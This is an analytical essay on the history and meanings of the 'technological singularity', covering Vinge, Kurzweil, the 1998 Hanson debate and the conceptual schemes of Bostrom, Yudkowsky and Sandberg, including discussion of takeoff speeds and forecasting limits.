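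The milder claim is easier to defend but hard to test. If the claim were only that progress is becoming *less* understandable, researchers could check whether ten-year forecasts become less accurate from one decade to the next. "Qualitatively" suggests a different kind of failure, perhaps one in which forecasters can't even name the right possibilities. A forecaster in 1900 might have underestimated the odds of a European war, but she could not have estimated the odds of a computer virus at all, because she had no concept of one. By that standard, though, the twentieth century was already qualitatively less understandable to the people of the nineteenth, even without superhuman intelligence.

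The stronger word, "unknowable", was also used after the discussion. Vinge gave a talk at the Long Now Foundation in 2007, and Stewart Brand, a co-founder, summarised it in *Vernor Vinge*. Brand wrote that Vinge still thought the most likely outcome was a transformation so profound that "the other side of it is unknowable". This is Brand's paraphrase, so it may be stronger than what Vinge said.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

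In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky presented the strong form of Vinge's position as the argument that a person would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman mind to predict what it would do. He compared this to chess, where a person would have to play as well as the computer Deep Blue to know where it would move. A 2019 article on the website Mind Matters turns the argument into a proof by contradiction. If someone could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself. She would then be as smart as the superintelligence, but by definition nobody is.

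The proof rules out only the ability to predict every decision. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will take an undefended queen without being able to play as well as the grandmaster. The proof therefore shows that people can't predict a superintelligence in full detail, but it leaves open how much they can predict.

The same article quotes a remark that intelligence involves "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Yudkowsky later made this point with chess. A beginner watching a very strong player against an average one can't guess the strong player's next move, but can be almost certain who will win. Both are true because the strong player wins by finding moves that the beginner would never have thought of. An even stronger player's moves would be harder to guess, and the win would be more certain.

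Chess ratings put numbers on this. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated d points above an opponent should on average score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

points a game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. With a lead of 400 points this comes to about 0.91, and with a lead of 800 points to about 0.99. The formula contains nothing about the moves.

It does assume that both players are trying to win at ordinary chess. In a variant called losing chess, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. A beginner who didn't know the players were using these rules would expect the stronger one to keep her pieces, but she would give them away efficiently. Her extra skill would make his forecast worse. Predicting outcomes from ability therefore requires knowing the goal, and an AI system's goal may not be written down anywhere people can read it.

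A forecaster who correctly identifies an agent's goal can predict only the outcomes that the goal covers. Someone who knows that White will win a chess game still can't tell which pawns will survive, and in some possible futures human survival would be just as hard to predict. Predicting from goals also works poorly when two opponents are evenly matched, because each one's skill offsets the other's. If several superintelligences with different goals were about equally powerful, an observer might know all their goals and still not know which would prevail. Bostrom's track hypothesis applies the same reasoning to the whole future, so it has the same limits.

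### Whose horizon?

Alexander Chislenko, another of the thirteen commenters, argued that unpredictability always depends on who is predicting. Every prediction, he wrote, is made by an observer who estimates certain quantities for a certain time ahead. He argued that the singularity had already arrived for most people, because they had never tried to understand how technology and society were changing together. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving.

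Bostrom had made much the same point a year earlier on the Extropians list, an email forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. Another member, Dan Clemmensen, had written that he used "singularity" as Vinge did, for the point past which prediction becomes meaningless. Bostrom replied on 1 September 1997 that a singularity in that sense would depend on the observer and the time. If he found a way to make some meaningful prediction about the future of intelligence, the singularity would not occur for him, even if computing power exploded and change accelerated immensely. He proposed calling the limit of prediction "the horizon" and keeping "singularity" for the event itself. He hoped the new name would also discourage people from using the idea as an excuse to stop thinking.

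How far ahead an observer can predict depends on the question as well as the observer. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead, but nobody can reliably predict the price of wheat a year ahead. If superhuman machines arrived tomorrow, forecasts of wheat prices would probably become useless at once, while eclipse tables would remain accurate unless someone changed the Moon's orbit.

Bostrom's distinction between the two names also resolves an argument from the following year. Michael Lorrey told the list that the singularity will always be in the future, because people who become more intelligent can also see further ahead. In reply, den Otter pointed out that if the singularity is the emergence of superintelligence, it will be a real event at a fixed time, perhaps thirty years away. Lorrey was describing the horizon, which recedes as people approach it, and den Otter was describing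 the event.

Vinge accepted that someone who became superhuman would regard the singularity as a horizon. He kept the word "singularity" because "horizon" suggested to him that the same person continues past it, and he expected a change too large for that. His example was an embryo that develops into a child. The child might count as an enhanced embryo, yet it seems wrong to say that the embryo has merely passed a horizon. This is a fair point about identity, but the limit of prediction still depends on the observer, since the parents can foresee a good deal about the child even though the embryo can foresee nothing.

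### Unknowable, but paradise or extinction

People contradict themselves when they say both that nothing can be known about life after the singularity and that it will be either paradise or extinction. The second claim rules out every mediocre future, including one in which superhuman machines exist and people still have jobs they dislike, and someone who knew nothing about the future couldn't rule that out.

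Complete ignorance doesn't justify even odds either. If paradise and extinction are the only outcomes listed, each might get a probability of one half. Adding a mediocre future cuts each to a third, and dividing that future into several kinds cuts them further. Anyone who offers fifty-fifty has therefore already made a judgement by choosing which outcomes to list. Mitchell Porter made fun of this approach in 1998, when he told the email list that he had discovered what would happen at the singularity by writing down the possibilities and flipping a coin.

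People can avoid the contradiction by offering paradise and extinction only as possibilities. Vinge did this in 1993, when he called human extinction "one possibility". But in the same essay he wrote that the world after the singularity would involve extremely fast communication between minds and would be too different to fit the classical frame of good and evil. In the *Wired* interview he said that the singularity would end the human era, just before he called everything beyond it completely unknowable. These predictions are compatible with "qualitatively less understandable", so that phrase describes what Vinge believed better than "unknowable" does.

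People can also predict an outcome without claiming to know how it will come about. Yudkowsky wrote in his 1998 comment that he couldn't model the singularity, but he answered "Yes" to his own question about whether it would be a good thing. He argued that superintelligent beings would be better than people at working out what is ultimately good, and more likely to act on it. As with the chess player, he was predicting the result from the goal, so he could consistently admit that he couldn't foresee the steps.

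The forecast depended on his assumption about the goal. It required that moral questions have true answers that any sufficiently intelligent being would find and follow, and he conceded that if they did not, "I could be suicidally wrong". He later gave up the assumption and expected human extinction instead, again without claiming to know how the machines would cause it. People can choose between his two forecasts without predicting a superintelligence's actions step by step, but they need evidence about what it would want.

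## How Vinge and Kurzweil combined the claims

In Vinge's 1993 essay, unpredictability is the last step in a case that begins with superhuman intelligence. He presented the essay that March at a symposium that NASA helped to sponsor. In the abstract to the symposium version, Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and added: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." His fuller case has three steps:

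1. Technology will soon create entities with greater-than-human intelligence, and this is the "precise cause" of a change comparable to the rise of human life on Earth.
2. When such entities drive progress, it will be much faster, and it will probably include the creation of still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale".
3. This brings people to a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

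Step 1 is superhuman intelligence, step 2 combines self-improvement with explosive speed, and step 3 is unpredictability. Vinge used step 3 to justify the word "singularity", although he considered step 1 more important.

### Arguments and analogies

Vinge based step 1 mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific years instead of a prediction like "within thirty years", which can be repeated forever. In notes added in 2003, he still thought the range reasonable.

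Nobody knew how much hardware was needed. Vinge reported on a 1992 workshop at Thinking Machines, a computer company, where most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. That put the date between 2002 and 2032, close to his own range. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power, and another thought they might be ten billion times too weak. If computing power doubled every eighteen months, a thousandfold gap would take about 15 years to close and a ten-billionfold gap about 50. Vinge conceded that if the second minority was right, the singularity might never happen.

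Step 1 also requires machines to get past the human level. Vinge wrote that if people could build a machine equal to themselves, there was "little doubt" that they could build a more intelligent one shortly afterwards, but he gave no separate argument for this.

Step 2 contains the essay's main argument, the comparison with natural selection that Hanson later disputed. If machines can run simulations far faster than people can imagine the results, that is a reason to expect faster progress, but not much of a reason to expect a series of ever more intelligent entities, each arriving sooner than the last. Vinge wrote only that there "seems no reason why" such a series would not happen.

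The argument also concerns the speed of thought, so it best fits what Vinge called weak superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs faster. But he believed the best guesses about the world after the singularity would come from thinking about minds that are better as well as faster.

Vinge supported step 3 only with comparisons. He wrote that the new era would differ from the human past as much as people differ from the lower animals. He asked what would happen a month or two, or a day or two, after the singularity arrived, and answered, "I have only analogies to point to", naming the rise of humankind. That example illustrates a change that earlier animals could not have foreseen, but it is a poor guide to what might happen in two days, because the first cities appeared hundreds of thousands of years after the first members of our species.

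Vinge was less committed to explosive speed than the most dramatic phrases in his 1993 essay suggest. He wrote there that the change might come "in the blink of an eye" and would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution. By the 2003 notes, he was treating explosive speed as one way the singularity might happen. He said that a hard takeoff would take a few hundred hours, but that a soft one would take decades and perhaps more than a century. A takeoff lasting a century would be slower than the spread of railways or electricity.

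### Two essences

Vinge called two different things the essence of the singularity. The first appears in his discussion of von Neumann, who he thought had meant normal progress, "not the creation of superhuman intellect". For Vinge, "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity", and without it people would get only a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

The second comes where he imagines a world without a singularity. Hardware stops improving in the early 2000s because people can't automate the design work needed for further improvement. They have very powerful computers, but nothing "wakes up", and there is never "the intellectual runaway that is the essence of the Singularity". Vinge thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and that it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

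Superhumanity is a level of intelligence, while an intellectual runaway is a fast process. A machine that was slightly better than the best scientists but never led to anything better would be superhuman without starting a runaway. Vinge probably saw no need to choose between them as the essence of the singularity because he expected the runaway to follow. Sandberg observed that the essay uses several meanings of "singularity", and these two passages are a clear example.

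Vinge credited Good with capturing the essence of the runaway, but complained that he did not pursue "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge wrote that a machine like the one Good described would no more be a tool for people than people are tools for rabbits. His complaint is fair to the passage he quoted, but less fair to Good, who in 1959 had raised the possibility of human extermination. When Vinge reread the 1965 paper for his 2003 notes, he found it "even more insightful" than the quotation. He noticed, for instance, that Good had proposed chess teams made up of people and machines.

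### Four routes

Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- People might build computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

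Vinge's singularity doesn't require self-improving software. Only the first route requires an artificial intelligence that can think by itself, and Vinge did not say that such computers must write their own software. The last route needs no artificial mind. In step 2, however, whatever superhuman entities arise will probably help to create better ones.

Vinge called using computers to improve human abilities "intelligence amplification", and thought it very likely a much easier route than AI because people already have the hardest parts of intelligence. In the symposium version, he added that the Internet was progressing fastest of the projects he had in mind and "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

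The route makes a large difference to step 2. Suppose biologists learned to produce children with superhuman intelligence, and those children grew up to design still more intelligent children. Each generation would take at least twenty years. Their brains would still use ordinary neurons, so Vinge's argument about much faster simulation would not apply unless they also had very good computers. The biological route could lead to superhuman intelligence, and even to repeated improvement, without anything like an explosion.

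### Kurzweil's law

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil based his own singularity on ordinary technical progress, which Vinge had considered insufficient. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that each stage of an evolutionary process produces methods that help create the next, so the rate of progress rises exponentially. He applied this law to biological evolution and technology. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limit, but he expected another to replace it and keep the exponential growth going.

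Kurzweil called the singularity "a rupture in the fabric of human history", caused by very rapid and profound technological change. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he similarly defined it as a future period in which the pace of change will be so rapid and its impact so deep that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". Neither definition mentions superhuman intelligence, though he expected it. He also quoted von Neumann's remark about accelerating technology, which he took to mean that human progress is exponential. His quotation from Good leaves out the condition that the machine be docile.

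Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so he expected the twenty-first century to see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. That calculation applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. If the rate rises continuously, the total is nearer 15,000 years. Either way, the century would see about a thousand times as much progress as the twentieth, because ten doublings multiply the rate by 1,024. It is less clear what is doubling, since there is no agreed unit for measuring progress across inventions as different as antibiotics, aeroplanes and the World Wide Web.

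A rate that doubles every decade is ordinary exponential growth, with a returns exponent (φ) of 1, not an intelligence explosion. But Kurzweil added a second level of growth, in which the growth rate itself rises because people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Using data on 49 calculators and computers, he found that computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

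This "double exponential" growth fits the pattern of an explosion in that its doublings keep getting shorter, but it is still finite at every date. In the growth equation, the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of capability, so growth is faster than with φ = 1 but eventually slower than with any φ above 1. Kurzweil wrote that growth rates would remain finite, and that the break in history would be apparent only to people with today's limited perspective.

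A later figure from Kurzweil raises a doubt about the second level of growth. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he wrote that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. That is between 13 and 14 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months. This is slower than the yearly doubling he had reported earlier, though the second level should have made it faster. The comparison is rough because he may not have measured the same kinds of machines.

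Kurzweil plotted milestones from the origin of life to the Web, comparing the time from each milestone to the next with how long ago the earlier one occurred. On logarithmic scales the points lie close to a straight line. By his count, it took two billion years to get from the first life to complex cells, and fourteen years from the personal computer to the Web. Both gaps are about half the time between the earlier milestone and the year he was writing. If that pattern had continued exactly, infinitely many milestones would have occurred by 2005.

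The line may therefore reflect how people remember history more than how fast history moves. Kurzweil answered that fifteen lists from different sources show the same trend. But the people who made them all looked back from roughly the same time, and recent events are easier to remember in detail. A historian in 1900 who listed the telegraph, the telephone and the motor car might have found a similar line ending in 1900.

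### The role of self-improvement

Kurzweil's account also includes self-improvement. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's, who invent ways to become even more intelligent. Once they were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster, he wrote, they would make a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so speed alone accounts for the century of progress, which makes the example a speed explosion rather than an intelligence explosion.

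Kurzweil used self-improvement to answer the objection that technical change must stop accelerating once people can no longer keep up. He replied that machines would by then be improving their own designs, so the trend could continue. Vinge thought the arrival of superhuman intelligence would make progress much faster than it would otherwise have been, whereas Kurzweil thought it would keep progress on a curve that began billions of years earlier.

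The two also had different reasons for thinking the singularity would come. Vinge wrote that if it can happen, it will, because every advance in automation gives someone an advantage, and a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. But he left open whether it can happen. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a critical work from 2025, describes Kurzweil as claiming that his exponential trend proves the singularity "not just likely but inevitable". A trend can't prove that something is inevitable, because trends can end. World population followed an accelerating curve for far longer than computers have existed, and then stopped following it.

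### From 2029 to 2045

Kurzweil expects human-level AI in 2029, when he thinks a computer will pass a valid Turing test, in which judges can't tell its conversation from a person's. He puts the singularity in 2045. According to PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, he stood by both dates in an interview about his 2024 book. He has claimed that 86% of his 147 predictions since the 1990s were right, according to Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil's predictions*. Even if he graded himself fairly, that record is weak evidence for the 2045 date, which depends on a separate calculation.

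That calculation is mostly about hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs it from Kurzweil's 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10^17 computations per second. If the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would provide 10^26 computations per second, his estimate for all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy that much, and each year's new machines would have a billion times the computing power of all those brains. Kurzweil placed the singularity in the mid-2040s because he thought the computing power of the early 2030s would not expand human intelligence profoundly enough.

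AI Impacts found it unclear why a billion should be the threshold, and why the events of the early 2030s would not already be disruptive. The pace is also a problem. Computing would have to double in value for money roughly every five months to become a billion times cheaper in about thirteen years. At the sixteen-month pace implied by Kurzweil's 2024 figure, it would take about forty years. The 2045 date therefore depends heavily on the second level of growth. It also depends on software, since Kurzweil agreed that hardware was not enough. He expected researchers to learn the rest by studying the brain with rapidly improving scanners.

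The sixteen-year gap between Kurzweil's two dates distinguishes him from Vinge more clearly than either date does. Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after people created superhuman intelligence. Kurzweil expects machines to surpass people well before the singularity, so a superhuman AI in the early 2030s would not by itself be a singularity in his sense.

Kurzweil's 2024 definition moved closer to Vinge's. He now uses "singularity" for the event in which people merge with AI by connecting their brains to artificial neurons in the cloud, which would give them millions of times the computing power they were born with. This is essentially Vinge's third possible route to the singularity, which Kurzweil now treats as the singularity itself.

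### Life after the singularity

Kurzweil admitted in 2001 that when he wrote his first book, in the 1980s, he had found it difficult to look beyond the arrival of superhuman machines. After thinking about it for twenty years, he believed that people could think abstractly well enough to make "meaningful statements" about life after such machines arrive.

Kurzweil made many predictions, including that tiny robots in the bloodstream would reverse ageing and that people would spend more and more time in virtual reality produced inside the nervous system, where they could choose different bodies for themselves and their partners. By the end of the century, he wrote, the nonbiological part of human intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence. It would then spread through the universe at the highest speed physics allows.

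Kurzweil also expected superhuman machines to look like "our devoted servants" to people who chose not to enhance themselves. Vinge's comparison with rabbits suggests the opposite. A trend in the price of computing can't settle this disagreement because it doesn't show what goals the machines will have. Kurzweil answered that the machines would grow out of human civilisation and remain part of it, but civilisations have often treated their own members badly.

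In 2024 Kurzweil partly returned to the claim of unpredictability. He wrote that the metaphor of a singularity captures "our inability to comprehend such a radical shift with our current level of intelligence", but added that people would enhance their minds quickly enough to adapt. Like Chislenko and Bostrom, he described a limit that depends on the observer and moves as the observer's abilities grow.

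| Claim | Vinge | Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence | Holds it, as the cause of everything else: "the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity" | Holds it, but expects it before the singularity: "our technology will match and then vastly exceed" the best human traits |
| Self-improvement | Holds it as a likely effect, though not only for AI: "the creation of still more intelligent entities" | Holds it, as what keeps the trend going: "machine intelligence's iteratively improving its own design" |
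| Explosive speed | Holds it in 1993: "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Weakens it in 2003 by allowing a takeoff of "decades, perhaps more than a century" | Holds it in a weaker form, as a smooth curve: "the growth rates remain finite, although extraordinarily large" |
| Unpredictability | Holds it: "our old models must be discarded" | Mostly drops it in 2001 and 2005: "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity". Partly restores it in 2024: "our inability to comprehend" |
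| Accelerating change | Holds it as a premise: "the central feature of this century" | Holds it as the foundation: "the rate of change itself is accelerating" |

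## How the claims were separated, 1998 to 2016

Vinge and Kurzweil each used the word "singularity" for several claims, so two readers could argue about it without discussing the same thing. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson asked people to criticise only Vinge's version, because he thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine one idea properly.

Hanson invited 34 people, counting himself. The list included I. J. Good, who had named the intelligence explosion; the AI researchers Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec; the physicist Freeman Dyson; and the economist Hal Varian. Thirteen people commented, but none of these five did. Vinge replied to each comment, and from 6 to 20 September the argument continued on the Extropians email list, where anyone could join in. In 2013 the anthology *The Transhumanist Reader* reprinted eight of the comments from Hanson's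 discussion.

Hanson wanted Vinge to "flesh out and defend his claims". He wrote during the debate that, if that failed, he would settle for general agreement that Vinge had not supported his vision with a coherent analysis. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that someone else's defence should also count. Hanson disagreed because he thought Yudkowsky's assumptions were too unusual to stand for Vinge's. He had already noticed that many people on the list expected big, fast change, but few agreed on what it would be or why it would happen.

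### Bostrom's question

Bostrom began his comment by observing that different authors, and sometimes the same author, meant different things by "the singularity". He separated three ideas, which he called Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability. Verticality is extremely fast technological change, which would appear as a nearly vertical line on a graph.

Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of the definition. If superhuman machines arrived and technology raced ahead, but people had predicted the main results fairly well, one could say either that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge was wrong about what it would be like. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question, but worth settling so that people did not talk past each other.

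If unpredictability is part of the definition of the singularity, critics can show that no singularity will happen by making a good argument that people can foresee something important about the superhuman world. If it isn't, the same argument corrects only one of Vinge's beliefs about the singularity.

Later in the comment, Bostrom considered what would happen if advanced nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things molecule by molecule, arrived without superintelligence. He thought progress would be very fast by the standards of 1998, but there would be no singularity because designing complicated machines would still take years. Superintelligence without nanotechnology might still bring one if it radically changed the world in a very short time. He in effect answered his own question by using "singularity" to mean a combination of superhuman intelligence and speed, leaving out unpredictability.

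Bostrom's scheme does not treat self-improvement as a separate claim. Verticality describes how fast technology changes, whatever the cause, and Superintelligence describes what exists at the end. He expected superintelligence to come from much better hardware, combined with neural networks, evolutionary programs or uploaded human brains, and none of these routes requires a machine to design its successor. AlphaEvolve's 1% saving in Gemini's training time would not fit any of the scheme's categories, because it is neither superintelligence nor vertical progress and has nothing to do with prediction.

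In his comment, Yudkowsky defined the singularity as runaway positive feedback and divided it into stages. In the slower stage, which he called Horizon, technology and intelligence improve each other, possibly for a generation. In the faster one, Transcend, an AI rebuilds itself, perhaps within a fraction of a second. This definition makes self-improvement central, but it has the opposite gap, because it provides no name for the view that superhuman machines are coming but runaway feedback is doubtful.

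### Other ways of dividing Vinge's idea

Hanson reduced Vinge's position to two claims. The first, that "smarter entities reproduce even smarter entities faster", combines superhuman intelligence, self-improvement and explosive speed. Someone who expects smarter machines to build even smarter machines, but to take longer each time, would have to reject this claim even though she accepts most of it. The second, that posthumans would be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish, is a strong form of the unpredictability claim.

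Max More also found two assumptions, but he divided them differently. The first was that superintelligence would follow human-level AI quickly and almost automatically. The second was that, once superhuman intelligence existed, everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks, and the old rules would no longer apply. He was separating how fast minds improve from how fast the world changes, and he doubted the second assumption even more than the first.

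More argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and would mostly have to work at their pace. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades, but productivity gains had begun to appear only in the previous few years, as firms reorganised their work around the machines. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His distinction is separate from the claim of explosive speed, which concerns only how fast self-improvement proceeds. An intelligence explosion could take place in a laboratory while a nearby hospital still had its old equipment and waiting lists.

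Michael Nielsen assumed for the sake of argument that people would build superhuman machines within a few decades. He thought Vinge's singularity required three further hypotheses:

- Dominant AI: such machines will take control of every area in which people care about being dominant.
- Incomprehensibility: if they do, people can make no predictions beyond that point.
- Defeatism: new technology will make possible anything that physics allows, so there is no point in trying to predict.

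Nielsen thought the first hypothesis was highly questionable. Very intelligent beings may not want power over everyone else or be able to get it, and he noted that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president. They may also have little reason to compete for the same resources. People and bacteria, for example, can both be called the dominant species on Earth, depending on what dominance means.

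Vinge liked the example and agreed that nobody dominates bacteria. He suggested that superhuman minds might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where they could process data faster, although second- and third-rate ones might remain on Earth. Dominance is not one of the four claims. It is easy to confuse with superhuman intelligence, but a machine could do every intellectual task better than any person without having control over anything.

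Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who preferred to call the singularity "the Spike", included Anders Sandberg's three versions of it in his comment. In the Transcension, people augment or upload themselves and become something completely different and unknowable. The Wall, or Prediction Horizon, is the date after which people can't predict or understand much of what is going on. The Inflexion Point is the moment when progress stops speeding up and begins to slow down.

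Sandberg considered the Transcension the most dangerous version, because people tended to treat it as destiny and stop asking questions. The Inflexion Point differs from the other versions because it marks the beginning of the end of rapid progress. On the standard S-shaped curve, growth is fastest when a quantity reaches half its ceiling, so saying that this kind of singularity had just happened would mean that the fastest progress was over.

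Mitchell Porter suggested collecting every singularity scenario, including those in which the singularity never happens, and finding the questions on which they differ. Each question would become one dimension of a table, and every empty cell would be a scenario that nobody had worked out. Vinge replied that almost every cell would have stories in it for a science fiction writer. The method gives sixteen cells when applied to the four claims, with a yes or no for each.

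### Two points and three takeoffs

Vinge warned in his replies that his conjectures did not all fit together, and he started from two points. The first was that superhuman intelligence is a plausible outcome "if our technical progress proceeds for another few years". The second was his mild claim about unpredictability, that progress after that would be "qualitatively less understandable". He repeated both in his answer to Broderick and in the message that Hanson forwarded to the list on 16 September.

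This version drops self-improvement altogether and removes speed from the definition, so a slow transition would no longer count against Vinge's concept. Vinge called Bostrom's Verticality "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence. He still expected the transition to be extremely fast, but told More that a slow one would be much safer and that he hoped for it.

Having removed speed from the definition, he needed somewhere else to put it. For planning purposes, he listed three cases:

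- The null case: the singularity doesn't happen, or nobody can recognise it.
- A hard takeoff.
- A soft takeoff.

The phrase "soft take-off" was slightly older than the debate, since Hanson's opening comment quoted Vinge using it for a change lasting about a century. In the list message, however, Vinge presented hard and soft takeoffs as alternatives and said that many mechanisms could lead to either. People could now agree that superhuman intelligence was coming and disagree only about the takeoff.

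The null case is less clear-cut than the other two because it covers two very different situations: a singularity that never happens and one that nobody can recognise. The second is hard to rule out. Vinge may have been thinking of an idea he mentioned to Nielsen, that people might mistake a superhuman intelligence for another force of nature.

Vinge also ranked the possibilities, although he called betting on them "really foolish". He thought a very hard takeoff through a large network of small, connected processors was the most likely. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage very complex software. Intelligence amplification and Metaman tied for third. Metaman, named after a book by Gregory Stock, is a scenario in which people and their machines gradually merge into a global organism. Vinge expected its takeoff to be very gentle.

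He also gave a reason why the distinction matters. He called a hard takeoff during an arms race one of the few really deadly developments he could imagine. Two states would each believe that the first to build a superintelligence would win for good. They would spy on each other with better and better technology, and in the final hours of the race both would take very large risks. In a takeoff lasting decades, the two governments would have time to notice the danger and negotiate, though they might not use it.

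Hanson gave up 33 minutes after he forwarded Vinge's message. "O.K. Uncle", he wrote, and admitted that he had been wrong to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to organize a discussion around. He concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson said that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would come, but that these were not part of his concept and he would not elaborate on or defend them. Hanson compared him to Eric Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but, as far as Hanson knew, had never publicly defended his private opinions about how soon it would arrive.

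Hanson's complaint is fair about the two points, which leave an economist almost nothing to test. But it is a little unfair to Vinge, who had given a reason for expecting speed, though only an analogy between machine simulation and natural selection. The outcome was more useful for separating the claims than Hanson thought, because Vinge, the person most closely associated with the word "singularity", had said that his singularity did not have to be fast.

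Hanson's hope for a focused discussion fared worse. Two days later Yudkowsky sent a parody of the Bible, collected in Finney and colleagues, in which the singularity reveals itself to each man according to his profession and at the end "they are still debating". Vinge the mathematician sees models breaking down, Hanson the economist sees a revolution like all the others, and Yudkowsky sees intelligence as the source of all power.

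### Yudkowsky's three schools

In his 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also contained his chess example, Yudkowsky divided writers on the singularity into three schools. He gave each school a modest "core" claim and a more ambitious "strong" one.

The core claim of the Accelerating Change school, which included Kurzweil, is that people expect about as much change as they have already seen in their lives, but should expect more because technological progress speeds up further progress. The school's strong claim is that technological change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so people can predict with fair precision when new inventions such as AI will arrive.

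Yudkowsky named only Vinge as an advocate of the Event Horizon school. Its core claim is that technology will soon improve on human intelligence, the source of all progress for a hundred thousand years, and that the result will be far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict anything about the future after that.

Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the Intelligence Explosion school. Its core claim is that technology comes from intelligence, so a technology that makes minds smarter creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that this feedback grows like a nuclear chain reaction and produces minds far beyond the human level before it meets any physical limit.

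Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support one another, but that the strong claims tend to conflict. If technology is accelerating, for example, the tools for improving intelligence should arrive sooner. Smarter minds can then improve intelligence further, and the world can become very strange. Someone who extends the present trend in computing to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts both of the other strong claims. She predicts a future that the Event Horizon school calls unpredictable, and she assumes that chips will keep improving at the pace set by human engineers, although the Intelligence Explosion school expects faster minds to take over the work.

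If computing power doubles every two years from 2040, it will double 30 times by 2100. In Solomonoff's speed explosion, if the first doubling also took two years from 2040, the thirtieth would come before the end of 2044.

The strong claims of the other two schools conflict less sharply. Absolute unpredictability rules out any prediction about the future after superhuman intelligence, including the forecast that machines will rise far above the human level. But this forecast concerns only what the machines will be able to do, so it is compatible with a weaker Event Horizon claim that only their choices are unpredictable.

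Yudkowsky's scheme comes closer than any of the 1998 schemes to separating self-improvement from explosive speed. The core claim of the Intelligence Explosion school is that self-improvement forms a loop, and the strong claim is that this loop is powerful enough to run away. Someone who thinks the returns exponent is below 1 could therefore accept the core claim and reject the strong one. Superhuman intelligence has no school of its own but is an assumption in two of them.

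Yudkowsky wrote that the Event Horizon thesis was the original meaning of "singularity", because Vinge had coined the word. That thesis covers only part of Vinge's position. In 1998 Vinge had said the prediction horizon was "part of what I wanted to convey", and he put the creation of superhuman intelligence first.

Yudkowsky also argued that a school of thought needs premises that lead to a conclusion, not just a definition. He rejected the Inflexion Point for this reason, since nothing seemed to follow from calling the moment of fastest progress a singularity. A fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", annoyed him most. He attributed it to people who had read a blog post about a newspaper article and concluded that some nerds expected the world to end.

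### Nine meanings, and some disclaimers

Sandberg was more inclusive. In his 2010 overview he listed nine meanings found in the literature, along with some of the people who held them:

- accelerating change, in which technology grows exponentially or faster (Kurzweil)
- self-improving technology, in which better technology speeds up the development of still better technology
- an intelligence explosion, in which smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop (Good and Yudkowsky)
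- the emergence of superintelligence (the Singularity Institute)
- a prediction horizon (Vinge)
- a phase transition to a new form of organisation, such as a global superorganism (the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin)
- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection brings larger rewards but also instability, and eventually a crisis
- an inflexion point
- infinite progress within a finite time.

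All four claims appear on this list in some form, although self-improving technology covers far more than AI. It would include steel that makes better machine tools, which then make better steel. The emergence of superintelligence is a separate item, with no condition on its speed or cause. Sandberg used the list to label mathematical models of growth, and the labels show that a model can fit some of the meanings without fitting others. In one of the simplest models, machine intelligence rises by the same amount each year until it passes the human level. He labelled this model as an emergence of superintelligence and a phase transition, but not as accelerating change.

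Sandberg then reduced the nine meanings to three groups: accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion leading to superintelligence. He credited Bostrom with noting this grouping in 1998 and Yudkowsky with discussing it in 2007. The groups closely match Yudkowsky's schools, but the credit to Bostrom is generous. Bostrom's "verticality" means that change becomes extremely fast, whereas accelerating change can continue for centuries at speeds people find comfortable. Bostrom had also listed superintelligence without an intelligence explosion leading to it. By combining superintelligence with the explosion, the three groups lose a distinction that the nine meanings had made.

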